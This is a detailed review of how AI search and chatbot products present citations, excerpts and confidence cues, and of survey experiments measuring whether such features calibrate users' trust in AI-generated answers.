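IBM's strategy of identifying source materials applies most directly to links. Designers may also treat links as a way to follow Microsoft's guideline 11, which is to explain why the system did what it did. A tool can put a link after each claim, group the links at the end of a paragraph, or list them below the answer.

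With a link after each claim, the tenant needs two minutes to check the two linked claims. She can also see that the address claim has no source, which is useful if she then researches the claim but harmful if she ignores it. If the tool puts both links at the end of the paragraph, they come directly after the address claim, which then appears to have two sources. She may accept the claim for that reason, and a study would record her decision as correct even though she had misread the links.

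A list of sources below the answer doesn't show the reader which page is cited for which claim. To check three claims against two pages, she may have to look for a passage six times instead of twice. For an answer with ten claims and eight sources, she could have to look 80 times, instead of ten times with one link per claim.

The companies' documentation describes how most of the leading products arrange their links. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, an announcement by Google vice president Budaraju (2026), covers Google's search results. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* covers its chatbot, and Microsoft's *Search with AI* covers Bing. For Perplexity, the details come from eWeek's *Perplexity AI Cheat Sheet* and AI Design Patterns' *Perplexity's citations teardown*, an unsigned interface review updated in June 2026.

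| Product | Links with the answer | Longer list | Preview or quotation | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Citations in some responses that use search | "Sources" button, when available | Preview on pointing at a citation, on desktop | OpenAI |
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Next to the relevant text | Suggested further reading after many responses | Site name or page title, on desktop | Budaraju |
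| Gemini | In or below some responses | Side panel | None mentioned | Google |
| Copilot | In the text and at the bottom | "Show all" opens a pane on the right | None mentioned | Microsoft |
| Bing AI Mode | Some of the references | "Show all" | Source details | Microsoft |
| Perplexity | Publisher's name after a claim, with a count of other sources | Side panel and separate tab | Page title and excerpt | AI Design Patterns |
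| Claude | Citations in every response that uses search | Source links for further reading | Quotations "when appropriate" | Anthropic |

Several of the longer lists mix sources with other links. Microsoft includes "related results" in Copilot's full list, OpenAI adds "other relevant links" to ChatGPT's, and Google notes that Gemini's links may lead to content related to parts of a response. These links are useful to someone who wants to read more, but they give the tenant extra pages to search for a passage that may not be there. They also depart from IBM's advice, because a page on a related subject is not source material for the answer.

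Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (August 2026) reported that ChatGPT's "Sources" button sometimes appeared inside a three-dot menu instead of below the response. OpenAI was either testing the change or introducing it gradually. With the button in the menu, users need an extra click to see the sources, and the article predicts that very few people will make it.

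In May 2026, Budaraju announced that Google would put more links right beside the relevant text. Her example is an answer about cycling along the Californian coast, with a link to a touring guide next to the point about terrain. She presents the change as a way to explore the web. A link chosen for exploration may be a poor one for checking, because a guide can be worth reading without containing the claim beside its link.

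Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, argues in AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* that links can be worse than no links because they give "a false sense of validity". If he is right, people who don't open the links should accept the penalty claim more often when it has a link. A study could test this by giving some participants the same text without links, and it could also vary where the links appear. Putting links after each claim should help people who open them find the error, but it should also make the address claim look weaker than putting them all at the end of the paragraph would.

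### Whether the supporting passage appears beside the claim

With only a link to the tenants' guide, the tenant still has to find one rule in a long document. Displaying the relevant passage beside the claim would apply Passi and colleagues' advice to help people verify an output. Designers can also show just the page's title, or have the link open the page at the relevant passage. According to Adobe's *Review citations and source content*, a citation in Adobe's AI Assistant to a file in the user's collection opens the file with the relevant content highlighted, but a citation to a web page just opens the page.

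Google's preview shows a site's name or a page's title, because Budaraju found that people may hesitate to click when they don't know where a link leads. Google also labels links to publications that the user subscribes to, and in early testing people were significantly more likely to click on those links. Both features show readers who published a page. The tenant would learn that the link for the penalty claim leads to a tenants' association, so she would have a reason to believe the claim but still wouldn't know what the association wrote.

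Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025) reports that Google also added short statements of why a link might be helpful to visit. A statement such as "What to do when your deposit is late" would describe the guide accurately but not mention registration.

An excerpt from the page is more useful, provided it is long enough. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, documentation for developers who build products on Claude, specifies that each citation includes up to 150 characters of the cited text. In its sample response, Claude states that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The excerpt, from Wikipedia, gives his dates and some of his professions but ends before mentioning a birthplace, so a reader can use it to confirm the date but not the town.

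In the deposit example, the same limit could hide the error. Suppose the guide reads: "Tenants who are still waiting for their deposit after 30 days can apply to the tribunal. The tribunal can order the landlord to pay twice the deposit if the landlord never registered it." The first 150 characters end at "twice the deposit". The tenant reads them in ten seconds and thinks she has confirmed the claim. If she had spent a minute on the page, she would have seen the condition.

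Complete passages should therefore lead more people to reject the penalty claim than bare links do, because checking takes ten seconds instead of a minute. Excerpts that stop before the condition should lead more people to accept the claim. A study that tests only complete passages would miss the second effect, so researchers need to vary where the excerpt ends.

### How the tool expresses uncertainty

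For guideline 2, Microsoft also suggests matching the precision of words and numbers to the system's performance, and alerting users when performance is low. Among its examples is the highlighting of uncertain text. These cues differ in how much they ask of the tenant:

- A cautious word takes no extra time. "A landlord who misses the deadline may owe you twice the deposit" is even defensible, since some late landlords also failed to register the deposit. But she still doesn't know whether hers owes it.
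- A percentage takes a few seconds to read and, as Google's guidebook warns, may not help her decide.
- Highlighting directs her to one claim. If it falls on the penalty claim, she can find the error in one minute instead of spending five on the whole answer.

The benefit of highlighting depends on how the tool chooses which claims to highlight. If it highlights claims without sources, it marks the address claim, which is true. If it highlights claims the model has low confidence in, it may miss the penalty claim, because the guide contains very similar wording. To mark the right sentence, the tool has to compare each claim with the page it cites.

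In 2024, Google described a Gemini feature that came close to this, a "double-check" button that ran a web search on the statements in a response. It highlighted a statement in green if the search found content likely to be similar, and in orange if it found content likely to be different. Google noted that the linked page wasn't necessarily the one Gemini had used. The penalty claim could easily have been highlighted in green, because a page that agrees with it on all but one condition is still similar. Google's current help page on Gemini's sources doesn't mention the button.

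The help pages on web search in ChatGPT and Claude don't describe any cue attached to individual claims either. This departs from the advice in IBM's principles and Microsoft's review, but not from Google's.

If people respond to highlighting, they should reject the penalty claim or the address claim more often when the tool highlights it. Researchers could highlight random places for a third group. If that group finds the error as often as the first group, the highlighting has only made people read more carefully, and the tool's estimate of its own uncertainty has not helped them.

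### When the tool asks a question or declines to answer

Deposit rules vary from place to place, and the tenant didn't give a location. Microsoft's guideline 10 covers this kind of doubt, and one of the patterns listed for it is "disambiguate before acting". The tool could ask where the flat is, a question she could answer in about five seconds, or it could guess. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may estimate a user's location from their internet address, and a VPN can affect the estimate. Anthropic says Claude may also estimate location from the internet address when a request needs local results.

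If the tenant has moved to another state, a system that guesses her location from her current internet connection could give her the wrong state's law. She could open every link and still miss the mistake, because each page would support the sentence that cites it. A note at the top of the answer stating the assumed location would take her a second to read and would let her notice the mistake.

The tool's confidence in its evidence may also be low. Guideline 10 has a pattern called "fall back to other strategies", and IBM suggests letting the system answer "I don't know". Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, shows a set of web links when confidence in the quality or helpfulness of a response isn't high enough. Google also tries not to show AI Overviews on subjects where the web has little good information, and may leave them out for breaking news.

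If the tool showed only the two links, the tenant would have to read both pages, which would take at least two minutes. She would find the correct deadline and the real condition for the penalty, but nothing about her address. A check of source quality wouldn't have triggered this fallback, because both pages are good. The tool left out a condition when it summarised one of them, and Google acknowledges that its AI answers may misinterpret web content or miss context.

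The tool could withhold only a single claim, which would preserve more of the answer. But if it removed every sentence without a source, it would delete the address claim and keep the penalty claim. The tenant would save the three minutes of research but would not learn that she has to send her address.

A tool that declines more often should give fewer wrong answers, but a fair test has to count unanswered questions against it. The test should also measure a possible side effect, because people who have seen a tool decline some questions may assume that it has checked the answers it does give. If so, they should accept the penalty claim more often than people whose tool answers everything, even though both groups read the same text.

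### How a user corrects or reports an error

Guideline 9 is to support efficient correction, and Microsoft illustrates it with patterns such as detailed editing and undoing automated actions. These suit a document or a changed setting. The tenant could edit the penalty sentence, but she would first have to know what the law says. The closest equivalent is to have the tool search again, and OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for a new search with a specific source, date or location. Typing a request to check the penalty on the government site would take her perhaps half a minute, and she would then have another answer to assess.

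According to AI Design Patterns, Perplexity has a more direct method, in which a user selects a passage in the answer and chooses "Check sources" to verify only that passage. The option appears only after the user selects text, so people who don't already doubt a sentence are unlikely to discover it.

Reporting an error is a separate task, covered by Microsoft's guideline 15, "Encourage granular feedback". For AI Overviews, Google offers a thumbs-down button and a "Report a problem" link with categories and a box for details. Perplexity has a flag icon below the answer, and Gomez, in *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, asks users to include the address of the query, a description of the error and the result they expected. A report like this could take two minutes, compared with two seconds for a thumbs-down, and mostly benefits other people.

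A thumbs-down on the deposit answer would also count against two true claims. AI Design Patterns notes that Perplexity's feedback options include "Wrong sources" and "Inaccurate", but users can't indicate which source is wrong. Both labels fit the penalty claim. A feedback button beside each claim would give the company more precise information but add some clutter.

All these methods require the tenant to notice the error first. If she believes the penalty claim, she won't report it until the landlord refuses to pay, and perhaps not even then. A company that judged its citations by the number of complaints would overlook many of the most convincing errors. To test this, researchers could plant equal numbers of dead links and unsupported citations and compare how often people report each. Dead links should attract far more reports. Buttons beside each claim should produce more reports that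 correctly identify the penalty claim, but may also lead people to report the address claim just because it has no link.

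## Survey experiments that test the guidelines themselves

*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) reports 18 online surveys, one for each of Microsoft's guidelines, that tested how the guidelines affect users. Two of the four authors, Vorvoreanu and Amershi, had helped write the guidelines. The surveys describe office software and a search engine rather than chatbots that cite sources, so they provide only indirect evidence about cited answers.

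### How the surveys worked

In a factorial survey, participants read short texts, called vignettes, and rate what each one describes. Researchers vary a few details and keep the rest the same, so they can attribute differences in the ratings to those details. This method lets them test a feature before anyone builds it.

Each participant read about two invented products with the same AI feature, one that applied a guideline and one that violated it. The survey on guideline 1 (make clear what the system can do) described a presentation coach. Users of one version were told that it would comment on their speaking speed, filler words and inappropriate language, while users of the other were told only that it would improve their presentation style. The researchers assigned the product names, Kelso and Ione, at random. Several participants liked the name Kelso better, and random assignment kept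 that preference from systematically favoring one version.

Each vignette ended with a sentence about performance. Some participants read that both products sometimes made mistakes but worked well most of the time. Others read that both sometimes made mistakes and sometimes worked well. Each participant therefore compared two versions of the feature but saw only one level of performance, good or poor.

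Participants rated each product on 13 seven-point scales. These covered feelings such as being in control, four aspects of trust (trust, reliability, suspicion and expected harm) and the product's quality. Participants then said which product they would prefer to use and why.

The researchers recruited 1,300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They discarded two surveys in which participants had not perceived the intended difference between the products. In the other 16, they excluded people who failed an attention check, which left 1,043 participants, between 60 and 69 per survey. These participants were more enthusiastic about AI than the American public, and 82% supported its development.

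### Effects on trust and perceived quality

Of the 1,043 participants, 904 (87%) preferred the product that applied the guideline. The table shows the results for the guidelines on stating abilities, stating reliability, limiting the service when in doubt, and explaining. Each effect size is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the guideline accounts for. Li and colleagues regard an effect as small from 0.02, medium from 0.13 and large from 0.26.

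| Guideline | Product that applied it | Product that violated it | Preferred the first | Effect on trust | Effect on perceived performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Abilities | Listed what the coach comments on | Promised a better presentation style | 55 of 64 | Below 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2. Reliability | "Here are designs you might like" | "Here are designs you will like" | No valid result | No valid result | No valid result |
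| 10. Doubt | Listed possible words when unsure | Inserted its best guess | 62 of 66 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 11. Explanation | Offered an explanation of its suggested charts | Offered none | 64 of 65 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Each survey used a different scenario, so these figures can't rank the guidelines.

Guideline 1 had no statistically significant effect on any rating, although most participants preferred the product that followed it. Twelve of them expected it to give more detailed feedback than the other product, a difference the researchers had not intended. Li and colleagues warn that stating a system's abilities clearly can make it seem more capable than it is, and advise designers to also state how reliable it is.

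The researchers' attempt to test a statement of reliability failed. Of the 60 participants who passed the attention check, 22 could not tell the two products apart. Another 20 noticed the change from "will" to "might" but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked, so at most 18 understood the wording as the researchers intended. The survey therefore produced no result for the guideline closest to trust calibration. Most participants missed a cue very similar to the music app's "we think you'll like" in Microsoft's earlier evaluation, and readers could just as easily overlook a cautious word in a chatbot's answer.

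Thirty-one participants said the list of words for guideline 10 would reduce errors. Both the guideline and the survey covered doubt about what the user wanted, not about facts.

The result for guideline 11 is more worrying for cited answers. Participants read in the vignette that an explanation was available but never saw one, and trust still rose. Li and colleagues point out that people might trust a system just because it offers an explanation, even an uninformative one. Links could have the same effect on readers who never open them.

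Higher trust did not always come with less distrust. Explanations had a negligible effect on how much harm participants expected. Two other guidelines, on timing and on learning from users' behaviour, raised trust but hardly changed suspicion or expected harm. This fits the finding by Scharowski and colleagues that trust and distrust are separate factors in the questionnaire that supplied the four trust items.

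Trust can also depend on a product's apparent intentions. In the survey on social bias, one search engine showed women and people of colour among its pictures of chief executives and doctors, and the other did not. The effect on trust was 0.30. Thirty-four participants said they preferred the first engine because it lacked bias or bad intentions. Nine others said its results reflected reality better, which concerns accuracy rather than intentions.

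### Why some participants preferred the other product

The remaining 139 participants (13%) chose the product that violated the guideline. The largest minority was 26 of 66, in the survey on contextually relevant information. One document editor in that survey defined acronyms the way the user's workplace used them, and the other always listed standard dictionary definitions. Eleven people found the tailored definitions too limiting, six worried about errors or trust, and four had privacy concerns.

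In another survey, a writing tool introduced its suggestions with either "Consider using" or "You made a mistake. Replace with". Of the 18 participants who preferred the second version, 13 liked its bluntness, which they took as a sign of confidence. One of them trusted it more than their own judgement, although both versions were equally accurate.

Three people rejected the presentation coach with the detailed description because they didn't want it to record them. Both coaches had to listen to the user, so the detailed description may just have made the listening more obvious.

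One participant's comment on an email program came close to describing appropriate reliance. The program sorted messages by importance, and one version let users mark contacts as important. The participant, who had read that the program performed poorly, preferred the version without this setting. They wrote that they would expect that version to fail and so would watch it more closely. None of the 13 ratings measured how closely people would check a product.

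### Whether the guidelines calibrated trust

If a guideline calibrates trust, its effect should depend on how well the product works. It should raise trust in a good product more than in a poor one, or lower trust in the poor one. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Across 16 surveys with 13 ratings each, Li and colleagues ran 208 tests for interactions, and six gave a p-value below 0.05. If there were no real interactions, chance would produce about ten such results.

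Taken at face value, the results show that the guidelines made products more appealing regardless of how well the products worked. An equal rise in trust could still be an improvement if people had trusted both the good and the poor product too little, but it would not help them tell the two apart.

Two of the six results concern explanations. Offering one raised trust more when performance was poor (p = 0.04), and also reduced expected harm more (p = 0.03). Li and colleagues suggest that explanations may mitigate the effects of poor performance. That would benefit a company whose product makes mistakes, but raising trust more when performance is poor is the opposite of calibration unless the explanations help people find those mistakes. Some participants expected them to, but none had seen an explanation. The evidence is also weak. Both effects were tiny, and the p-values, which the study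 describes as adjusted for multiple tests, match the unadjusted values for its published test statistics. Correcting for the 13 ratings in that survey would raise both p-values to about 0.2.

The surveys could also have missed real interactions. The researchers planned for at least 65 people per survey, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium effect (*f* = 0.18). They argue that the surveys had enough statistical power because most medium and large effects were significant. This argument is reasonable for a guideline's overall effect, but interactions are often harder to detect.

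Suppose a guideline raises trust by one point in a good product and half a point in a poor one. The average rise is 0.75 points, and the difference between the two rises is 0.5. Each participant saw only one level of performance, so researchers have to estimate the difference by comparing two halves of the sample, which gives it twice the margin of error of the average rise. Relative to its margin of error, the difference is then only a third as large as the average rise, and a survey would need about nine times as many people to detect it equally reliably. If the guideline raised trust only in the good product, the difference would be as easy to detect as the average rise. The surveys on guidelines 10 and 11 would therefore probably have detected an effect limited to good products, but could easily have missed one that was merely larger in good products than in poor ones.

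For comparison, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a study of simulated academic advising, based its sample size specifically on detecting an interaction between an adviser's performance and the type of AI involvement. It needed 158 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a larger effect (*f* = 0.25), partly because each person experienced only one of the six conditions.

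The vignettes conveyed performance in a sentence that differed by only a few words between the good and poor products, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. Participants could pass the attention check by agreeing with a statement that repeated this sentence, which showed that they had read it but not that they had imagined using a faulty product. The two vignettes shown side by side also described performance identically, so the comparison drew attention only to the guideline. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence was no substitute for the frustration of using a product that fails. They suggest leaving performance out of such surveys until someone finds a better way to simulate it.

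Other researchers have let participants experience different levels of reliability. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers 65 papers from 2012 to June 2022. In one experiment it describes, participants used systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable and then rated their trust. Mehrotra and colleagues also argue that people can hardly demonstrate trust when they have nothing to lose. About 78% of the user studies they reviewed included some risk, mostly through points or bonus pay. In the guideline surveys, everyone who finished received the same $5, and participants lost nothing when the products made mistakes.

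Li and colleagues defend vignettes by citing two studies, one on dropping out of alcohol treatment and one on social support for quitting smoking, in which responses to vignettes predicted behaviour. They agree that researchers still need to show the same for computing systems. Their own vignettes could not have measured overreliance, because they gave participants no correct or wrong outputs to accept or reject.

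### The same participants, divided by problem-solving style

*Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the same data, so it is not independent evidence that the guidelines work. It used 1,016 of the 1,043 participants, after excluding 27 who failed a further attention check. The participants had also answered 36 questions about how they approach technology, covering their attitude to risk, confidence with computers, motivation, way of processing information, and way of learning. For each of these five styles, the researchers split participants at the median and compared the two groups' ratings.

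Anderson and colleagues found 112 disparities across 15 of the 16 surveys. Of these, 33 concerned attitudes to risk, and in 30 of the 33 the risk-averse group gave the lower ratings. In the survey on explanations, 61.3% of the people who did not feel in control of the product without an explanation were risk-averse. Offering an explanation helped both groups, but almost all of the people who still did not feel in control were risk-averse. Anderson and colleagues suggest that risk-averse users may need to see what an explanation contains, whereas others feel in control just from knowing that one is available.

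The total of 112 differences is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten ratings, five styles, two products and 16 surveys allow 1,600 comparisons, and chance alone could make about 80 of them significant. The total also includes differences that were not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The consistent direction of the differences is stronger evidence. In 95 of the 112 cases, the lower ratings came from people at the same end of each scale, such as those who were more averse to risk or less confident with computers.

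Anderson and colleagues treat lower ratings as a sign that a product serves some users worse. That makes sense for feelings of control, but less so for trust. Someone who reads that a product makes mistakes and trusts it less may be better calibrated than someone whose trust doesn't drop. The reanalysis can't show which group was better calibrated, because it combines the good and poor performance conditions.

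The research group has since run a field study with three teams working on real AI products. Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues report 83 instances of six types of "inclusivity bug", meaning design problems that put some kinds of users at a disadvantage. The teams' fixes addressed 47 of the 83 instances.

### How few studies follow the guidelines

Mehrotra and colleagues found that only around 10% of the papers they reviewed followed established guidelines in designing for appropriate trust. This is partly because the review includes papers from as early as 2012, well before the companies published their guidelines in 2019. The reviewers also note that most industry guidelines aim to build trust, and that of those they examined, only Google PAIR's guidebook offers advice on calibrating it.

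The 10% figure measures how often researchers use guidelines, not whether the guidelines work. Many of the other papers test features that the guidelines recommend. About 52% of the papers try to make systems more transparent, for example through explanations or confidence scores. But driving and military tasks are among the most common subjects, and results from those tasks may not apply to someone reading a paragraph with links.

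## Experiments on how much people say they trust cited answers

In the surveys of Microsoft's guidelines, merely offering an explanation raised trust. Three research teams have come closer to testing whether links also raise trust. They showed people AI-generated answers, randomly varied what appeared with the text, and asked them how much they trusted each answer.

### Whether links raise trust

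Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Each participant read nine answers that Google's AI Overviews had produced a few months earlier. Five answered policy questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. The others covered inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and climate change. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed. Li and Aral reversed the bias ratings and averaged the five ratings into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share each answer with an interested friend.

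All six groups read the same answer text. One group saw it plain, with a statement that AI had generated it. Four other groups each saw one addition to this: clickable references, coloured highlighting, an introduction to how the system works, or the percentage of users who had supposedly found such answers helpful. The sixth group saw the text laid out as an ordinary search result, with a statement that AI had not written it. The table compares the other five groups with the one that saw plain AI answers.

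| Change to the plain answer | Trust (7-point scale) | p-value for trust | Willingness to share (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | +0.091 | 0.03 | +0.121 |
| Highlighting | −0.157 | Below 0.01 | −0.179 |
| Introduction to the system | −0.011 | 0.77 | +0.011 |
| Percentage who found it helpful | +0.018 | 0.64 | +0.022 |
| Ordinary search result | +0.043 | 0.27 | +0.141 |

Li and Aral calculated the p-values by reshuffling the participants among the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone produced an effect as large. Their main analysis gives a p-value below 0.001 for references, but it treats nine ratings by one person as if they came from nine people. They also conclude that people trust AI answers less than ordinary search results. The reshuffling test does not support this (p = 0.27), although participants were less willing to share the AI answers.

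References raised trust only slightly. The average rose by 0.091, as if one participant in eleven had rated every answer one point higher and the rest had not changed their ratings. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and people outside the technology industry.

Answers without references have since become unusual on Google. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, the share that AI Overviews answered rose from 42% to 67%. References accompanied 92% of AI answers to non-Covid queries, but only 50% of AI answers to Covid queries.

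Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found a larger effect when people asked their own questions. In March 2024, 303 participants each typed in ten questions, received answers of up to three sentences from ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and others saw five. The researchers found the citations by running a web search on the finished answer, so even the valid ones were post-hoc links, and the paper does not report whether the linked pages supported the answers.

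Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher with one citation than with none, but the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Relative to the spread of the ratings, the increase was more than twice as large as Li and Aral's. The web search also caused a short delay only for people who saw citations, and some of them may have taken it as a sign that the system was working on their question.

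Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that sources had no clear effect. In June 2025, they showed a screenshot of one question and one answer to 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Depending on the group, the answer came with source icons alone, source icons with a phrase about how far the sources agreed, a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a confidence percentage, or none of these.

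People who saw source icons trusted the answer slightly more than people who saw a percentage, but not significantly more than people who saw no indicator. Differences between the six displays accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in trust. Participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment tested only the appearance of having sources.

The effect of links may also depend on the question. Łajewska and Balog (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Trust Me on This* and found that naming sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the sources. Li and Aral's results only partly fit this pattern. References significantly raised trust in three of their nine answers, those on inflation, jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police, but had no significant effect on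 the answer about vaccine schedules, which is at least as factual as the one about police oversight.

### Whether people notice bad links

Li and Aral made a second version of seven of their nine answers by replacing one link in each. In five answers the new link was broken, and in two it led to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the reference group saw the altered version of three of these answers, chosen at random, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings of answers with and without a bad link.

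Trust was 0.021 points lower with a bad link, which could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, any real loss was probably at most about 0.05 points, roughly half of what references had added. This conclusion applies mainly to broken links. For irrelevant pages, the margin of error was about 0.13 points in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a loss as large as the entire increase in trust from references.

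Aral and colleagues, who still cite the experiment as a 2025 preprint, write that links raised trust even when they were "incorrect or hallucinated". This summary is broad, since the experiment replaced at most one link in each answer.

The two answers that Li and Aral did not alter also contained errors. The answer on fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. References significantly raised trust in this answer. This is the experiment's clearest example of links making a wrong answer look better, but it is only one answer. The vaccine answer misreported the age range on the page it cited, and references did not significantly raise trust in it.

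Few participants seem to have followed the links. People who saw answers with references spent about six seconds longer on each page than people who saw plain answers, and made about one extra click, anywhere on the page, for every three pages. Participants clicked most on the first page, so Li and Aral also looked at people whose first answer had a bad link. These people did not trust that answer or the later ones significantly less.

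Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving some participants random citations instead of valid ones lowered trust by 0.268 points on the ten-point scale. The random citations came from the answers to other people's questions.

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nine that the researchers chose | Ten of the participant's own |
| Bad version | One link replaced | All links random |
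| How to notice | Click on a broken link | Point the mouse at a citation number |
| Comparison | Same people, with and without a bad link | Different people |
| Effect on trust | −0.021 on a 7-point scale, not significant | −0.268 on a 10-point scale, reported as significant |

The bad citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment were easier to notice than broken links, which look like any other link until someone clicks on them. Participants saw only numbers in brackets after the answer, but pointing the mouse at a number showed its web address. If someone had asked about the moon and the address mentioned a recipe, they could see the mismatch without opening the page.

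Who asked the question may also matter. People who choose their own questions probably care about the answers and may know which websites to expect. Li and Aral's participants judged answers to questions they hadn't asked, and many may have had no interest in following a link about tax revenue.

These differences can explain only part of the result, because participants pointed at a citation in 193 of the 1,976 cited answers. In the other 90%, they saw nothing that distinguished random citations from valid ones. Answers whose random citations participants had checked averaged 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. That drop would have to be about 2.7 points for checked answers alone to account for the whole penalty of 0.268. Checking a random citation also did not significantly lower trust in later answers.

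Chance may account for much of the rest. Ding and colleagues' published code treats the ten ratings from each participant as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the true margins of error would be almost twice as large as the published ones. The increase in trust from having citations would still be statistically significant, but the decrease from random citations would not. Most participants in both experiments probably never discovered that a link was bad.

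Ding and colleagues also report that citations raised trust even when they were random. Their two main coefficients, taken at face value, imply that answers with random citations were rated about 0.13 points higher than answers with none, but ratings varied so much that this gap could easily be due to chance. In their only direct comparison, answers whose random citations participants had checked were rated slightly lower on average than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73), and the difference was not significant.

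Checking citations was associated with lower trust, but the experiment can't show which came first. Ding and colleagues use the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, which suggests that people check because they already have doubts. People may also lose trust because of what they find. The researchers counted pointing at a citation number as checking, even if the person didn't open the page. People with five citations were more likely to check at least once than people with one (59 of 101 versus 24 of 96), perhaps partly because a passing mouse is more likely to touch one of five numbers.

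In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted an answer more also clicked slightly more, which seems to contradict this. But about four-fifths of the ratings in that analysis came from groups whose answers had no links, so most of the clicks cannot have been attempts to check a source.

### Highlighting, confidence labels and other cues

Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average, but green marks on high-certainty statements seem to have cancelled out the effect of orange marks on doubtful ones. Each participant in this group saw some answers with only orange marks and others with both colours, and trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone. If each version made up about half of the answers, the average of −0.157 implies effects of about −0.33 for orange alone and +0.01 for both colours. This conflicts with Li and Aral's own conclusion that highlighting lowered trust even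 when it marked high-certainty statements as well as doubtful ones.

Li and Aral used green for statements with valid references and orange for claims that conflicted with evidence they had found online. They did not base the colours on the model's estimate of its own confidence. Participants read that the colours showed whether Google Search had found similar or different content, much like the double-check feature Google once described for Gemini.

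Lower trust in an answer with disputed claims may be an improvement, but participants rated each answer as a whole, so the scores don't show whether they doubted the orange claims in particular or thought less of the answer overall. They also spent about five seconds less on each page than people who saw plain answers, which does not suggest that they read more closely.

Unlike the other two teams, Warren and colleagues deliberately varied whether the answer was right. Some participants read that a snake plant needs little water, and others that it needs daily water and direct sunlight. The physics answer either correctly divided force by mass or multiplied them. The medical answer gave either the usual starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, or five times that dose.

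Participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as correct ones. On a five-point scale where 4 meant "mostly accurate", correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Participants trusted the medical answers least, but mistakes in those answers could also do the most harm.

The confidence displays affected how accurate people thought an answer was about as much as whether it was correct did. Warren and colleagues assigned high or low confidence at random, so the display gave no information about whether the answer was right. Among people who saw a display, perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. In the same group, it also averaged 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. High confidence raised perceived accuracy about as much for wrong answers as for correct ones, with no significant difference between the two effects.

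The same response would help if the displays were accurate. If they had shown high confidence on every correct answer and low confidence on every wrong one, the gap in perceived accuracy between the two would have roughly doubled, to 0.3 points. That is still small for a decision such as whether to take five times the usual dose.

On average, a general description of the system had no effect on trust. Li and Aral adapted the description from Google's account of AI Overviews. It listed advantages, including a claim that the system significantly reduces false statements, and limitations such as misinterpreting sources. It is closer to the statement of abilities in Microsoft's guideline 1 than to an explanation, which is what Li and Aral call it, because it describes the product rather than any particular answer. The survey on that guideline also found no significant effect on trust. However,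 the description raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, to whom Google's claims were presumably newer.

The experiment also displayed a percentage of users who supposedly found an answer helpful, chosen at random between 65% and 95% for some answers and between 5% and 35% for others. Trust was 0.213 points lower with the low percentages, ten times the difference that a broken link made. People could see the percentage without clicking, but had to click a link to discover that it was broken.

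### After people learn the right answer

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer they had seen was correct and asked them to rate their trust again. The type of display no longer had a significant effect. On the five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong.

Trust fell most after wrong answers shown with high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should lean towards showing low confidence. The evidence for this is weak, because the extra fall accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in how trust changed (p = 0.02), and trust in high-confidence answers tended to start higher, so it had further to fall. Showing low confidence more often would also make correct answers look worse, which could increase underreliance.

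In ordinary use, people rarely receive a correction right after reading an answer. The tenant with the missing deposit, for example, has to decide what to demand before she learns that the penalty claim is false. Ratings given before the correction are therefore more relevant for judging a design. Each participant also saw only one answer, so the experiment cannot show whether people who have believed a confident mistake become more careful with the next answer or start opening links.

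### From ratings to decisions

None of the three experiments required participants to act on an answer. Li and Aral's question about sharing comes closest, but participants risked nothing by saying they would send an answer to a friend. How a small change in average trust affects decisions could depend on whose ratings change. Suppose people act on an answer when they rate it at least 5 out of 7. If the rise of 0.091 points comes entirely from people who move from 6 to 7, links change no decisions, but if it comes entirely from people who move from 4 to 5, links lead one more reader in eleven to act.

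A single rating also combines judgements about different claims. The tenant might rate the whole answer 5 out of 7 because she believes the deadline and the address rule but rejects the penalty claim. Another reader might be vaguely unsure about all three claims, give the same rating and still demand $2,000 from the landlord.

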